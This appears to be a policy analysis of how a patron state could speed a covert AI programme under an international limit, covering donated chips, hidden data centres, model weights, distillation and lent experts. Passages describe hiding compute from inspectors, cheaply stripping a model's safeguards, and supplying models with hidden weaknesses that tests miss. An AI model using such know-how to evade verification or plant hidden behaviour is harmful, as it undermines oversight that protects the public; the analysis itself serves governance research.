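The table compares the effects of technology and protection on an imaginary programme. The programme takes 15 years alone, or nine with a patron's technology. Each year outsiders have a 10 percent chance of stopping it, or 2 percent if a major power protects it.

| Help received | Years needed | Chance of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 21 percent |
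| Technology only | 9 | 39 percent |
| Protection only | 15 | 74 percent |
| Both | 9 | 83 percent |

Protection raises the chance of success far more than technology does here, although only technology brings the finishing date forward. Protection's advantage depends on how likely outsiders are to stop an unprotected programme. If that chance were only 3 percent a year, the programme would finish 63 percent of the time without help, 76 percent with technology and 74 percent with protection.

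The real risk is hard to estimate, but Pakistan's record suggests that losing aid was not a very serious danger. Pakistan continued its enrichment work after the United States cut aid in 1979, and built a more dependable arsenal after the 1990 cut. Relief from sanctions probably saved it little time, apart from any it gained by spending the extra money. An air strike on Kahuta would have set the programme back much more, but it is unclear whether American friendship with Pakistan prevented one.

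Kennedy's pressure on Israel in 1963 came too late to stop the reactor. MIT's *A look at how countries go nuclear* reports Narang's view that Israel was able to finish its weapons in the 1960s partly because of tacit support. This is plausible for the years after Kennedy, but Israel would have had little to finish without the French reactor and reprocessing plant, which probably saved it three to nine years.

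The best evidence would come from programmes that received either technology or protection from other states, but not both. The contrast between Syria's bombed reactor and North Korea's surviving one suggests that protection matters, but South Korea's ability to retaliate against the North, and the North's ability to retaliate against Seoul, may have mattered more than China's protection. It is even harder to find a state that had a protector but got no technology from anyone.

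Another way is to follow a single programme as its protection comes and goes. If work slowed whenever American pressure rose and recovered when it eased, protection probably saved time. American pressure changed on Pakistan from 1979 to 1981 and on Israel from 1961 to 1963, but neither programme shows an obvious slowdown. Government records could also show whether Washington ever had a serious plan to stop either country, but Cohen and Burr noted in 2015 that more than a hundred American documents on Dimona from 1960 and 1961 alone were still classified.

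## Could a patron supply a covert AI programme with compute?

With a patron's chips, a covert programme could finish a large training run in months instead of years. The patron could ship the chips to the recipient, let the recipient use a data centre over a network, or host the whole project in its own territory. A state with few chips would gain the most. But only a handful of governments have many chips to spare. Training is also only part of the work, so the whole programme would speed up much less than the training run.

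No international limit on AI is in force yet, so the nearest evidence comes from the trade in American chips that export controls are meant to keep out of China, and from researchers' estimates of how large a data centre a state could hide.

### Shipping, lending and hosting

| Channel | What the recipient gains | What the patron can withdraw | What outsiders could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipping chips | Machines under its own control | Replacements, spare parts and software support | Shipments, gaps in sales records, a new site in the recipient state |
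| Remote access | Compute without a building | All of it, overnight | A data centre in the patron state, but not who uses it |
| Hosting | Compute, and practice in running it | The site and the machines | A data centre in the patron state, and foreign staff near it |

Shipping chips most resembles the Soviet delivery of the Lanzhou enrichment plant. The patron can't easily take the machines back, but it can withhold spare parts and let them wear out. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia H100 chips, which researchers use as a standard unit of compute, unexpected faults interrupted training 419 times in 54 days. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) cites this figure to show how much hands-on repair a large cluster needs. A recipient without spare parts would lose machines steadily, though it might still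 finish a training run that took a few months.

Governments may be able to cut off access to future chips more easily. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, list licences built into a chip's software and remote "kill-switches" among the controls in published treaty proposals. A patron that issued short licences could disable chips it had shipped years earlier by refusing to renew them, a control the Soviet Union did not have over the Lanzhou enrichment plant.

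Remote access is probably the quickest channel to set up and the one that leaves the recipient most exposed. The patron controls the machines that hold the recipient's data and its half-trained model, so it could copy or delete both. A government that remembered how the Soviet Union withdrew its experts from China in 1960 would want a more secure channel.

A hosted team learns to run a large cluster, a skill it mostly wouldn't gain by renting time on someone else's machines. If the patron later closes the site, the engineers take that skill home, as the Chinese physicists took theirs home from Dubna. But the presence of many foreign engineers near the site for months or years could help expose the project, as the presence of French workers did at Dimona.

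### How much time would more chips save?

Suppose a training run needs 5×10^26 arithmetic operations, and each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 manages in practice. The time it takes is:

training time = total operations ÷ (number of chips × operations per chip per second)

The run takes 1.25×10^8 seconds, or about four years, on 10,000 chips, and about 145 days on 100,000. A patron that supplied the other 90,000 chips would shorten it by a little over three and a half years.

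That figure is probably too high, because hardly any programme would choose a four-year run. Suppose that each year, better methods halve the computing needed to train a given model. A programme with 10,000 chips could wait a year, start a run that takes two years instead of four, and finish after three years in total. The patron's chips would save about two and a half years compared with that plan. The saving would be closer to the original figure if an agreement slowed research into better methods, or if the covert programme couldn't find out about them.

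Whether a state needs a patron's compute depends even more on the size of the training run. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, four published proposals would ban training runs above limits from 10^24 to 10^27 operations. A state with 10,000 chips could reach the strictest limit, proposed by Scher and colleagues, in about three days, so it would hardly need a patron to break that rule. A patron's compute matters if dangerous models need far larger runs than the rule allows.

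At the other extreme, 100,000 chips would not be enough to keep up with the leading companies. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, projected in *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* that the largest training run could use the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s within two years if trends held.

Some of the work, such as dealing with faults, does not shrink when a programme gets more chips. At the rate Meta recorded, the example run would have about 6,900 interruptions on either 10,000 or 100,000 chips, because the number of faults depends on the total chip-hours. With ten times as many chips, engineers would have to deal with the same number of faults in a tenth of the time. If each one stopped the whole run for ten minutes, the stoppages would add about 48 days in either case, which is 3 percent of the four years the run would take on 10,000 chips but a third of the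 145 days it would take on 100,000.

Before a large training run, researchers test designs on smaller models. Extra chips shorten this stage somewhat by letting them test more designs at once. But each round depends on the results of the last, and people need time to work out what to try next. Collecting and cleaning the training data depends more on staff and access to sources than on chips.

The table combines these stages for an imaginary programme that does them one after another. The training times come from the formula, and the other figures are invented.

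| Stage | 10,000 chips | 100,000 chips | 1 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data and engineering | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Experiments | 12 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| Training run | 48 months | 5 months | half a month |
| Testing and correction | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Whole programme | 78 months | 29 months | 22.5 months |

The first 90,000 extra chips from a patron save the programme about four years. The next 900,000 save only another six and a half months, because by then training is no longer the slowest task on the critical path.

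If AI systems take over most of the engineering and experiment design, the recipient can use extra chips to run more of these systems, which would also shorten the stages that now depend on people. A patron's compute would then save more time than the table shows.

### Who has chips to spare?

Roughly 75 percent of the world's AI compute is in the United States, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank. The supply of new chips is even more concentrated. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, that three firms make the high-bandwidth memory those processors need, and that only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Most governments could therefore replace chips they gave away only by buying more from a few companies.

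China is the most plausible patron besides the United States, because it designs and makes its own AI chips. But it has few to spare. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia with chips equivalent to about 81,000 H100s. Using satellite images and public records, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* that the site, though one of the largest in China, has only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data centre. To supply the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, China would have to give up more computing capacity than the entire Horinger site has. The United States could supply the same amount with less than a tenth of Colossus 2.

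New production won't quickly relieve the shortage. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put Huawei's output of compute at roughly a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. Memory is a large part of the problem. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported that Huawei postponed worldwide sales of its AI chips in September 2026 because it could not meet demand at home. The Chinese government could overrule that decision, but buyers in China would then get fewer chips.

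That would probably include China's leading developers. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips in Inner Mongolia, and TechNode (2026) reported that the schedule depends on how many of them Huawei can make. DeepSeek intends to use the chips to answer users' requests and has no current plans to train models on them.

Chinese chips can train large models, though. Huawei did the main training of a 505-billion-parameter model entirely on its own chips, according to Open Source For You's *Huawei Open Sources 505B openPangu AI, Drops Weights And Code* (2026). But the recipient would need more patience and more engineers than with Western chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented, and says Chinese developers will probably keep preferring Western chips for training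 when they can get them. Libya's trouble with its centrifuges suggests that a recipient with few skilled people might get much less from Chinese chips than Huawei does.

Huawei's chips would also be harder to hide, because they seem to need more power. The Horinger site has about 2.1 kilowatts of power for every H100-equivalent. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the draw of 100,000 actual H100s at about 130 megawatts, or 1.3 kilowatts each. If Horinger is typical, a recipient using Huawei's chips would need about 60 percent more power than one using H100s for the same compute.

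A smaller country could be a patron if it has large data centres on its territory, even if foreign companies own the machines. Its government could lease a data centre or take it over. But it could not easily replace the chips it committed to the covert programme, and the chip suppliers' home governments could punish it by blocking further sales.

### Smuggled and rented chips

China has obtained a lot of American compute without a patron. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The central estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of the country's compute.

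Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways, from reports of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and from reports of dealers selling them in China. The first method depends heavily on the share of smuggling that journalists and officials detect, which Epoch AI assumed was between 10 and 80 percent. Publicly alleged cases add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, but courts have not yet ruled on most of these cases.

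In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a front company, which allegedly sent many of them on to China. In another case, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

These are accusations against firms and their staff, and the American government was trying to stop the trade. Such smuggling is illicit procurement, even when the buyers have links to a state. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months, and that most of these buyers had ties to the Chinese government and defence industry. It also traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia.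 Being on a smuggling route does not make these countries patrons, just as the workshop in Malaysia that supplied Khan's network did not make Malaysia one.

If smuggling works this well, a patron might save a recipient very little time. The central estimate averages roughly 27,000 H100-equivalents a month over 2024 and 2025, when Epoch AI thinks the smuggling took place. At that rate, a single buyer could collect 100,000 in under four months.

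But those chips went to many customers in a country where reselling them was legal, and the controls came from one foreign government. A covert programme would have to gather its chips in secret, perhaps while inspectors from several countries tracked every new chip from the factory. A patron that already owned the chips could save such a programme years, or supply chips it could not get any other way.

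Chinese firms have also rented chips abroad, on an even larger scale. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian article based on reporting by the *South China Morning Post*, puts China's remote access to foreign data centres at the equivalent of about 1 million H100s in 2026 and forecasts 2.8 million by the end of 2027. American export controls generally allowed such rentals in April 2026, when Epoch AI published its smuggling estimate. These rentals are ordinary commerce, and the host government may not know what the customers are training.

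The forecast for 2027 may already be out of date. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* that in November 2026 the US government and American AI companies moved to stop Chinese companies from buying smuggled chips, renting chips abroad and training their models on American models' answers. It is too early to know how well this will work. Chinese companies could lose access to the chips they rent, but they can go on using smuggled chips they have already bought.

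A patron could give a covert programme more dependable access to compute than a company renting it out, because the patron would know what the programme was for and could resist pressure to cut it off. But that access would depend on the patron's continued commitment. Soviet help to China was backed by signed agreements, yet it ended less than three years after the most important one.

### How large a data centre could a state hide?

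If the recipient runs the chips in its own country, it has to hide the building that houses them. Some estimates of how much compute a state could conceal cover a single site, while others cover everything the country might hide.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, made one of these estimates for Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development. A comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes its figures.

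| Estimate | How much a state could hide | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Koopmanschap and Barten, no concealment | A site of up to about 10,000 H100-equivalents | Other states study satellite images, and the site has normal cooling equipment |
| Koopmanschap and Barten, with concealment | Possibly a site of 10,000 to 100,000 | The state disguises the site, by means the estimate does not model in detail |
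| Koopmanschap and Barten, from sales records | At most about 1 million in total | All the chips without a known owner are in hidden sites |
| *Additional research for Plan A* | 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute, with a median of 1.5 million H100-equivalents | China starts diverting chips a year before the deal, and both governments act competently |

The figure of 10,000 is based on how visible a site's cooling equipment is. A site of that size uses about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. At 1,000 H100-equivalents, the equipment looks like that on a hospital or supermarket. The estimate is based on one study, in which a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that.

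Recognising a data centre in a picture is easier than finding one in a whole country. 404 Media's *Researchers are hunting America for hidden datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that its search could miss obscure sites of up to 100 megawatts, ten times the size in the classifier study. Epoch AI relies on news reports and other public sources to decide where to look. Intelligence agencies have more information, but they would also be looking for sites that someone had tried to hide.

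The estimate from sales records is a very loose upper limit. Of about 20.2 million AI chips in the world, Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million. Many of those are presumably in small companies' server rooms. Running them all in one place would take more than 1,000 megawatts, which would be very hard to conceal.

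Power is a less reliable clue for smaller sites, because a state can generate its own electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that some aircraft carriers have reactors that could supply 100,000 H100s, so a site of that size might not need the public grid. But few states can build such reactors, and those that can are among the least likely to need a patron.

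Some people have suggested hiding data centres under the sea. Teague and colleagues think power and cooling would be manageable for the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, but repairs inside sealed capsules would be a severe problem. Outsiders could also watch the shipyards and the roughly 60 cable-laying ships that such a project would depend on. Teague and colleagues conclude that a state would more probably put its data centre underground or disguise it as an industrial building.

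The Plan A estimate of 1.5 million H100-equivalents is much higher than the others, and that many chips could finish the example run in about ten days. The estimate covers everything a large country might divert, possibly across many sites, and does not allow for the chance that someone finds the chips later. The scenario also has the deal begin around 2029, when the world should have many more chips. A comment in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* gives the group's view that a covert project would have about one-thirtieth of the compute that the leading companies had before the deal, and about a 10 percent chance of reaching AI at the level of top human experts undetected before 2040.

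That estimate is for China, which has its own chips to divert. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) sets other countries aside on the ground that none of them can really do much with AI. That may be true of a small state working alone, but a patron could give such a state 100,000 chips that it could not make, buy or divert itself.

A patron could also spare the small state from building a hidden site by letting it use a data centre that everybody already knows about and hiding only who the customer is. The estimates above don't cover this case, because they are all for data centres that a state is trying to hide. If the patron has joined the agreement, inspectors may be able to measure the power its machines use, and *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) found that such measurements can expose most disguised training runs within a day. If the patron has not joined,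 other states would have to rely on spies, informants and records of payments or travel.

A gift of compute would leave fewer financial records than a purchase. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers financial and procurement intelligence well suited to catching a state that spreads its training over several smaller sites. It estimates that secretly developing a model on the scale of the largest Llama 3.1 would cost about $441 million under the limits Scher and colleagues propose. Buying the chips would leave a trail of orders and payments, which a state might avoid by borrowing its patron's existing machines.

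## Could a patron supply models and skilled people?

A patron could supply a trained model and keep its own copy, whereas supplying chips would leave it with fewer. The weights of even very large models fit on a disk that a courier could carry. A covert AI programme that received them could skip its own training run, which took four years on 10,000 chips in the earlier example. At present, this would probably save well under a year, because companies soon publish models almost as good for anyone to download. It could save several years if an international limit stopped those releases. Skilled people would help most with the parts of AI research that models still do badly.

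### A finished product in a file

With the weights and enough chips, a recipient can start running the model within days. The patron can't monitor how the recipient uses the model or switch it off. The recipient can train the model further for its own purposes, which takes far less compute than training one from scratch. It can also remove the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, put the cost of removing the safeguards from one Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of compute.

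Like donated bomb fuel, donated model weights let the recipient skip the slowest and most expensive part of the work. The 50 kilograms of uranium that China apparently gave Pakistan were enough for only two bombs, and left China with that much less for its own. Weights, by contrast, can be copied and aren't used up when the model runs, so the recipient can run as many copies as it has chips for.

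Weights are as easy to copy as a weapon design. The Chinese design that reached Pakistan turned up in Libya about twenty years later as copies of copies, and China had no way to recall it. But a weapon design is only a set of instructions. Pakistan tested its design in 1983 and then had to wait for fuel, whereas a state with a model's weights needs only chips to run the model.

Both comparisons leave out that a model can help make its successor. In that respect, a model is more like the enrichment plant at Lanzhou, which produced uranium after the Soviet experts had left.

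A gift of weights also reduces how much compute the state has to hide, because running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, is an open-weight model, which means anyone may download its weights. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the weights, according to Shen (2026), in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of 35 H100 chips, which hold 80 gigabytes apiece. If a state allowed 50 chips per copy, to leave room for the work in progress, a site with 1,000 chips could run 20 copies. Its cooling equipment would look like a supermarket's. If each copy handled 50 tasks at once, an invented figure, the state would have the equivalent of 1,000 assistants.

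The same model would still do much more for the patron, which would have more compute to run it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes an offhand estimate by the analyst Peter Wildeford that AI companies run their models with about 10,000 times as much compute as members of the public do. A small state with a donated model would have an amount of compute somewhere between the two.

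Outsiders would struggle to detect the transfer. The House Homeland Security Committee notes that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, and that the results are much harder to trace than a piece of equipment. The committee was worried about Chinese models in American businesses, but a government that received a model in secret could disguise it in the same way.

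The recipient couldn't be sure what the patron had trained the model to do. The committee also warns that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests miss. A patron could exploit this by supplying a model that worked badly on certain tasks or left weaknesses in the code it wrote. A cautious recipient would test the model for months before relying on it, which would reduce the time saved.

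### Code, data and a model's answers

A patron could also hand over the code and data it used to train the model. These are closer to a weapon blueprint than the weights are, because the recipient still has to do the training. In the earlier example, they might save most of the year the programme spends on data and engineering, but they would not shorten the training run unless the code was more efficient. A recipient that gets only the weights has a working model but may not know how to make another.

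Companies that publish a model's weights often withhold the training data and much of the code. A patron may therefore help more by supplying data and code than by supplying weights, since the recipient can already download good weights for free.

A recipient can also learn from a stronger model without having its weights. The recipient sends the model a very large number of questions, records the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. Developers call this distillation. The recipient needs a reasonably capable model to start from and chips to train it on, but it avoids some of the slow work of learning how to produce good answers.

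Chinese developers have allegedly distilled American companies' models without permission. The House Homeland Security Committee, citing federal investigations, reports that major developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the answers of leading American models. The committee concludes that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities taken this way. This conclusion is hard to verify from outside, and the committee was arguing for restrictions on Chinese models. If it is right, distillation has helped some very large programmes stay close to the frontier.

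Collecting a model's answers without the supplier's approval is a form of illicit procurement. With a patron's approval, the recipient would not need fake accounts and could ask as many questions as it liked. The patron might also let it see the model's intermediate reasoning, which companies often hide from customers. A patron that did not want to hand over its model's weights might prefer this arrangement because it could end the access at any time, although the recipient would keep the answers it had already collected. But a recipient can also use a free model as the teacher, so the patron's model helps only to the extent that it is better than the free one.

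### How much is already free?

In December 2026 the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best publicly available proprietary model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how much earlier a publicly available proprietary model first reached each open-weight model's score on a common scale. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier open-weight flagship models were between two and six months behind when they came out.

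Epoch AI, using its own index, found an average gap of four months between January and May 2026. The two measures agree fairly well, but both average over many skills. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found a larger gap in hacking and computer defence. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a gap of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly.

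A model can be close to the frontier overall and still be much worse at one dangerous skill. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind the frontier when Moonshot released its weights. But it scored 32.2 percent in a British and American government assessment of its hacking ability, while top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). One of the benchmarks tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a complete attack (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). A recipient that mainly wanted to attack other states' computers would have gained a lot from a patron's model that month.

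The House Homeland Security Committee disputes the assumption that Chinese models are safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Its main example is a model from the Chinese company Zhipu that could reportedly build complete attacks about as well as an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Five months is close to Barry's six or seven, so the disagreement is smaller than it sounds.

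Free models are good enough that American companies often choose them over the best proprietary models, even though they have easy access to both. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, were using Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. They chose these models because they were cheap, worked well and were easy to customise, and those qualities would also appeal to a secret programme. But a covert AI programme might need the most capable model available, which a company doesn't need for answering customers' questions.

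As long as companies keep publishing weights, a patron's model saves roughly as much time as a free model takes to catch up with it, which is three to seven months on these figures. The saving may be longer if the patron supplies a model it has not released to the public. Raschka cautions that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real gap could be wider than the measured one.

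How much a patron could add also depends on which state it is. Because the leading open-weight model is Chinese, a Chinese patron could add only what its companies have not published. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to about the end of 2025 Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, so China's unpublished models may be no better than what American companies already sell. An American patron could offer more, although it would first have to get the weights from a private company. China would become a more valuable patron if its companies stopped publishing their best models. The House Homeland Security Committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to them.

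### How quickly does a gift age?

A donated model doesn't wear out, but better ones soon overtake it. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, measures this progress with a "time horizon", which is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If a recipient never improved its copy, the ratio between the frontier's horizon and the copy's would be:

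ratio = 2^(months since the gift ÷ months per doubling)

If the frontier's horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it doubles about 3.3 times in a year and becomes about ten times as long. A donated model that could do 27-hour tasks would by then compete with models that could do tasks that take about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. The table compares this pace with the pace under a pause that makes progress four times slower.

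| Time since the gift | Frontier's lead at the present pace | Frontier's lead with progress four times slower |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.8 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 3.2 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 year | 10 times | 1.8 times |
| 2 years | about 100 times | 3.2 times |

The doubling time seems fairly reliable as a description of METR's tests. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data, allowing for more uncertainty about how long people take on the tasks, and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 percent. With an error of that size, the leading model's horizon after a year would be between about eight and 13 times the other's. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of more than two, but if both were wrong by the same factor, the ratio between them would not change.

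The practical meaning of a tenfold lead is less clear. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, showed that going from three-minute tasks to 30-minute ones was much easier for AI models than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time-horizon estimates based on METR's measure with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80 percent success rate, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolated. If these findings are right, a donated model would fall behind more slowly in real work than the table suggests.

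A model's age may not matter to a recipient that wants one particular ability. Libya was willing to pay for a bomb design from the 1960s because a bomb built to it would still have destroyed a city. Likewise, a model that can do what the recipient wants now will still be able to do it in five years. But a recipient needs newer models if it wants to keep up with rivals, or to break into computers whose owners defend them with newer models.

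A donated model would also be outdated after a few months, when the recipient could download a better one. To keep the recipient ahead, the patron would have to keep sending new models, and each transfer would be another chance for someone to notice the help.

A legal pause would change this, because an agreement that stopped large training runs would keep companies from making and publishing stronger models. If the frontier hardly moved, a model donated at the start of the pause would still be close to it years later. The model might fall somewhat behind as people found better ways of using existing models, or if other states were also cheating.

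The pause would also preserve the patron's lead over free models. Suppose the best model before the agreement was six months ahead of any free one. Without a pause, a recipient could wait six months for a free equivalent. During the pause, it would have to train a comparable model itself, which took 29 months with 100,000 chips and 78 months with 10,000 in the earlier example. Receiving the patron's model would save six months today, but could save between two and six years during a pause. The recipient could shorten its own training considerably by starting from the best free model, but it would still have to do the rest of the work in secret.

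### Can a donated model speed up research?

A covert programme might use a donated model mainly as a research assistant, writing code, designing experiments and analysing results to help build a better model of its own. The best public evidence on how much this helps is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

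METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and that METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. If Anthropic's pace had doubled and 80 percent of the increase came from AI, its pace without AI would have been about 1.2 times the old one. AI assistance would then have made Anthropic about 1.7 times as fast (2 ÷ 1.2).

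These figures are very uncertain. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and is 1.4 times when it includes models from all developers. If the acceleration was 1.4 times and AI was again responsible for 80 percent of the increase, AI assistance would have sped Anthropic up by only about 1.3 times. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

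The redactions are weak evidence that a patron could save a recipient time with documents alone. Anthropic described them as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", though a company also has other reasons to keep its data private.

The speed-up might not carry over to a covert programme, because Anthropic has experienced researchers, huge amounts of compute and unreleased models. A recipient with few programmers might gain more from a model that writes code, but it would have fewer people to judge the results.

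A patron's model also helps only to the extent that it saves more time than a free one would. Suppose that a free model cuts a third from the length of every stage except the training run, and that the patron's better model cuts half. The table applies these invented figures to the earlier programme.

| Model used for research | Whole programme on 10,000 chips | Whole programme on 100,000 chips |
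|---|---|---|
| None | 78 months | 29 months |
| Free open-weight model | 68 months | 21 months |
| Patron's better model | 63 months | 17 months |

With 10,000 chips, the patron's model saves 15 months compared with having no model, but the programme could save 10 of those months without the patron's help. With 100,000 chips, the model saves 12 months, 8 of which the programme could save without that help. With fewer chips, the training run takes up most of the schedule, so shortening everything else makes less difference.

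The table leaves out more efficient training methods, which might be the largest benefit. If the assistants found a method that halved the compute needed, the run on 10,000 chips would take 24 months instead of 48. That would save more time than all the other improvements together. Whether a donated model could find such a method is much harder to predict than whether it could write code.

The assistants also need chips to run on. If the programme set aside 1,000 of its 10,000 chips for them throughout the training run, the run would take about five months longer, cancelling half the time the free model saved. Testing the assistants' ideas also takes compute, and a programme with little of it could soon have far more ideas than it could test. A gift of weights would therefore be worth more to a recipient that also had a patron's chips.

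### Could a patron send experts?

A patron could lend its own engineers, as North Korea did in Syria. It could also train the recipient's staff in its laboratories, as the Soviet Union did for China, or let them work at its companies. How much this would help an AI programme depends on how much of the work requires tacit knowledge.

Some of it clearly does, such as keeping a large training run going. In the earlier example, faults that each took ten minutes to deal with added 48 days to the run. If an inexperienced team needed an hour for each, they would add about 288 days. Engineers on loan from the patron would save about eight months, whether the run used 10,000 chips or 100,000. The real saving would probably be smaller, because the recipient's staff would get faster with practice and could write software to handle common faults.

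How to interpret results may be even harder to learn from documents. METR noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure what to make of it. A recipient that stole the same data would have the same problem, and its staff would be less experienced.

On the other hand, the small gap between open-weight models and the frontier suggests that tacit knowledge is a fairly low barrier for a strong team. Moonshot got within about three months of the best model on sale, as far as anyone knows without borrowing a team from an American company. Amazon can hire in the same labour market as the leading American companies, yet its open-weight model was about three months further behind than Moonshot's. However, Amazon may have held back its best work, and Moonshot may have trained its model on American models' answers.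 Both companies also had experienced engineers, so their results are weak evidence about a state starting with almost none.

A state with money can sometimes recruit foreign engineers without a patron, and A. Q. Khan's career shows how much one well-placed employee can take home. But a single recruit would probably know only part of how a leading company trains its models, just as each of the British scientists at Los Alamos had seen only part of the laboratory. A patron could send a whole team that had already worked together and let it ask colleagues at home for advice. It could also stop the recruits' old employer from suing them, which matters to people who hope to go home one day.

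Capable models reduce the need for some of these people. These models are strongest at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as writing code or finding out why a program crashed. A recipient might therefore need fewer engineers to keep its machines running than it would have in 2024.

Models seem much less able to replace people who decide what to work on. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI gave six models 11 realistic tasks from its own work, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and concluded that they could "not yet" automate the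 organisation. None of these tests measured whether a model could direct a secret training programme, but choosing between uncertain research plans is more like these tasks than like fixing a crashed program.

A few experienced research leaders might therefore save a recipient more time than a hundred ordinary engineers, especially if the recipient already had a good model to do the engineering. Their advice would help it avoid months of experiments that were unlikely to work. This advantage may not last, since models are also improving at open-ended tasks, though METR finds them still weaker at these than at coding.

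A pause could also make experts easier to recruit. If an agreement banned their work, some researchers at the leading companies would lose their jobs or become frustrated, and a covert programme could offer to let them continue. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried that other states would hire former Soviet weapons scientists, so they paid for those scientists to do civilian research.

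## Would a patron take the risk, and could an agreement prevent it?

Under an international limit on AI, few governments would have both the means to help another state's covert programme and a good reason to do it. The most likely patrons are governments that doubt the dangers the limit is meant to prevent, or that want work done abroad because inspectors are watching at home. The most detailed draft agreement would make it hard for them to supply chips, but would do much less to stop them from handing over a trained model or protecting a programme from inspection.

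### Why a patron might help

A shared enemy motivated the largest nuclear transfers and could motivate a patron again. Finke assumes that American models would be about seven months ahead of Chinese ones when an agreement began. Freezing both sides at that point would preserve the American lead, and a government that resented this might try to offset it by strengthening an ally.

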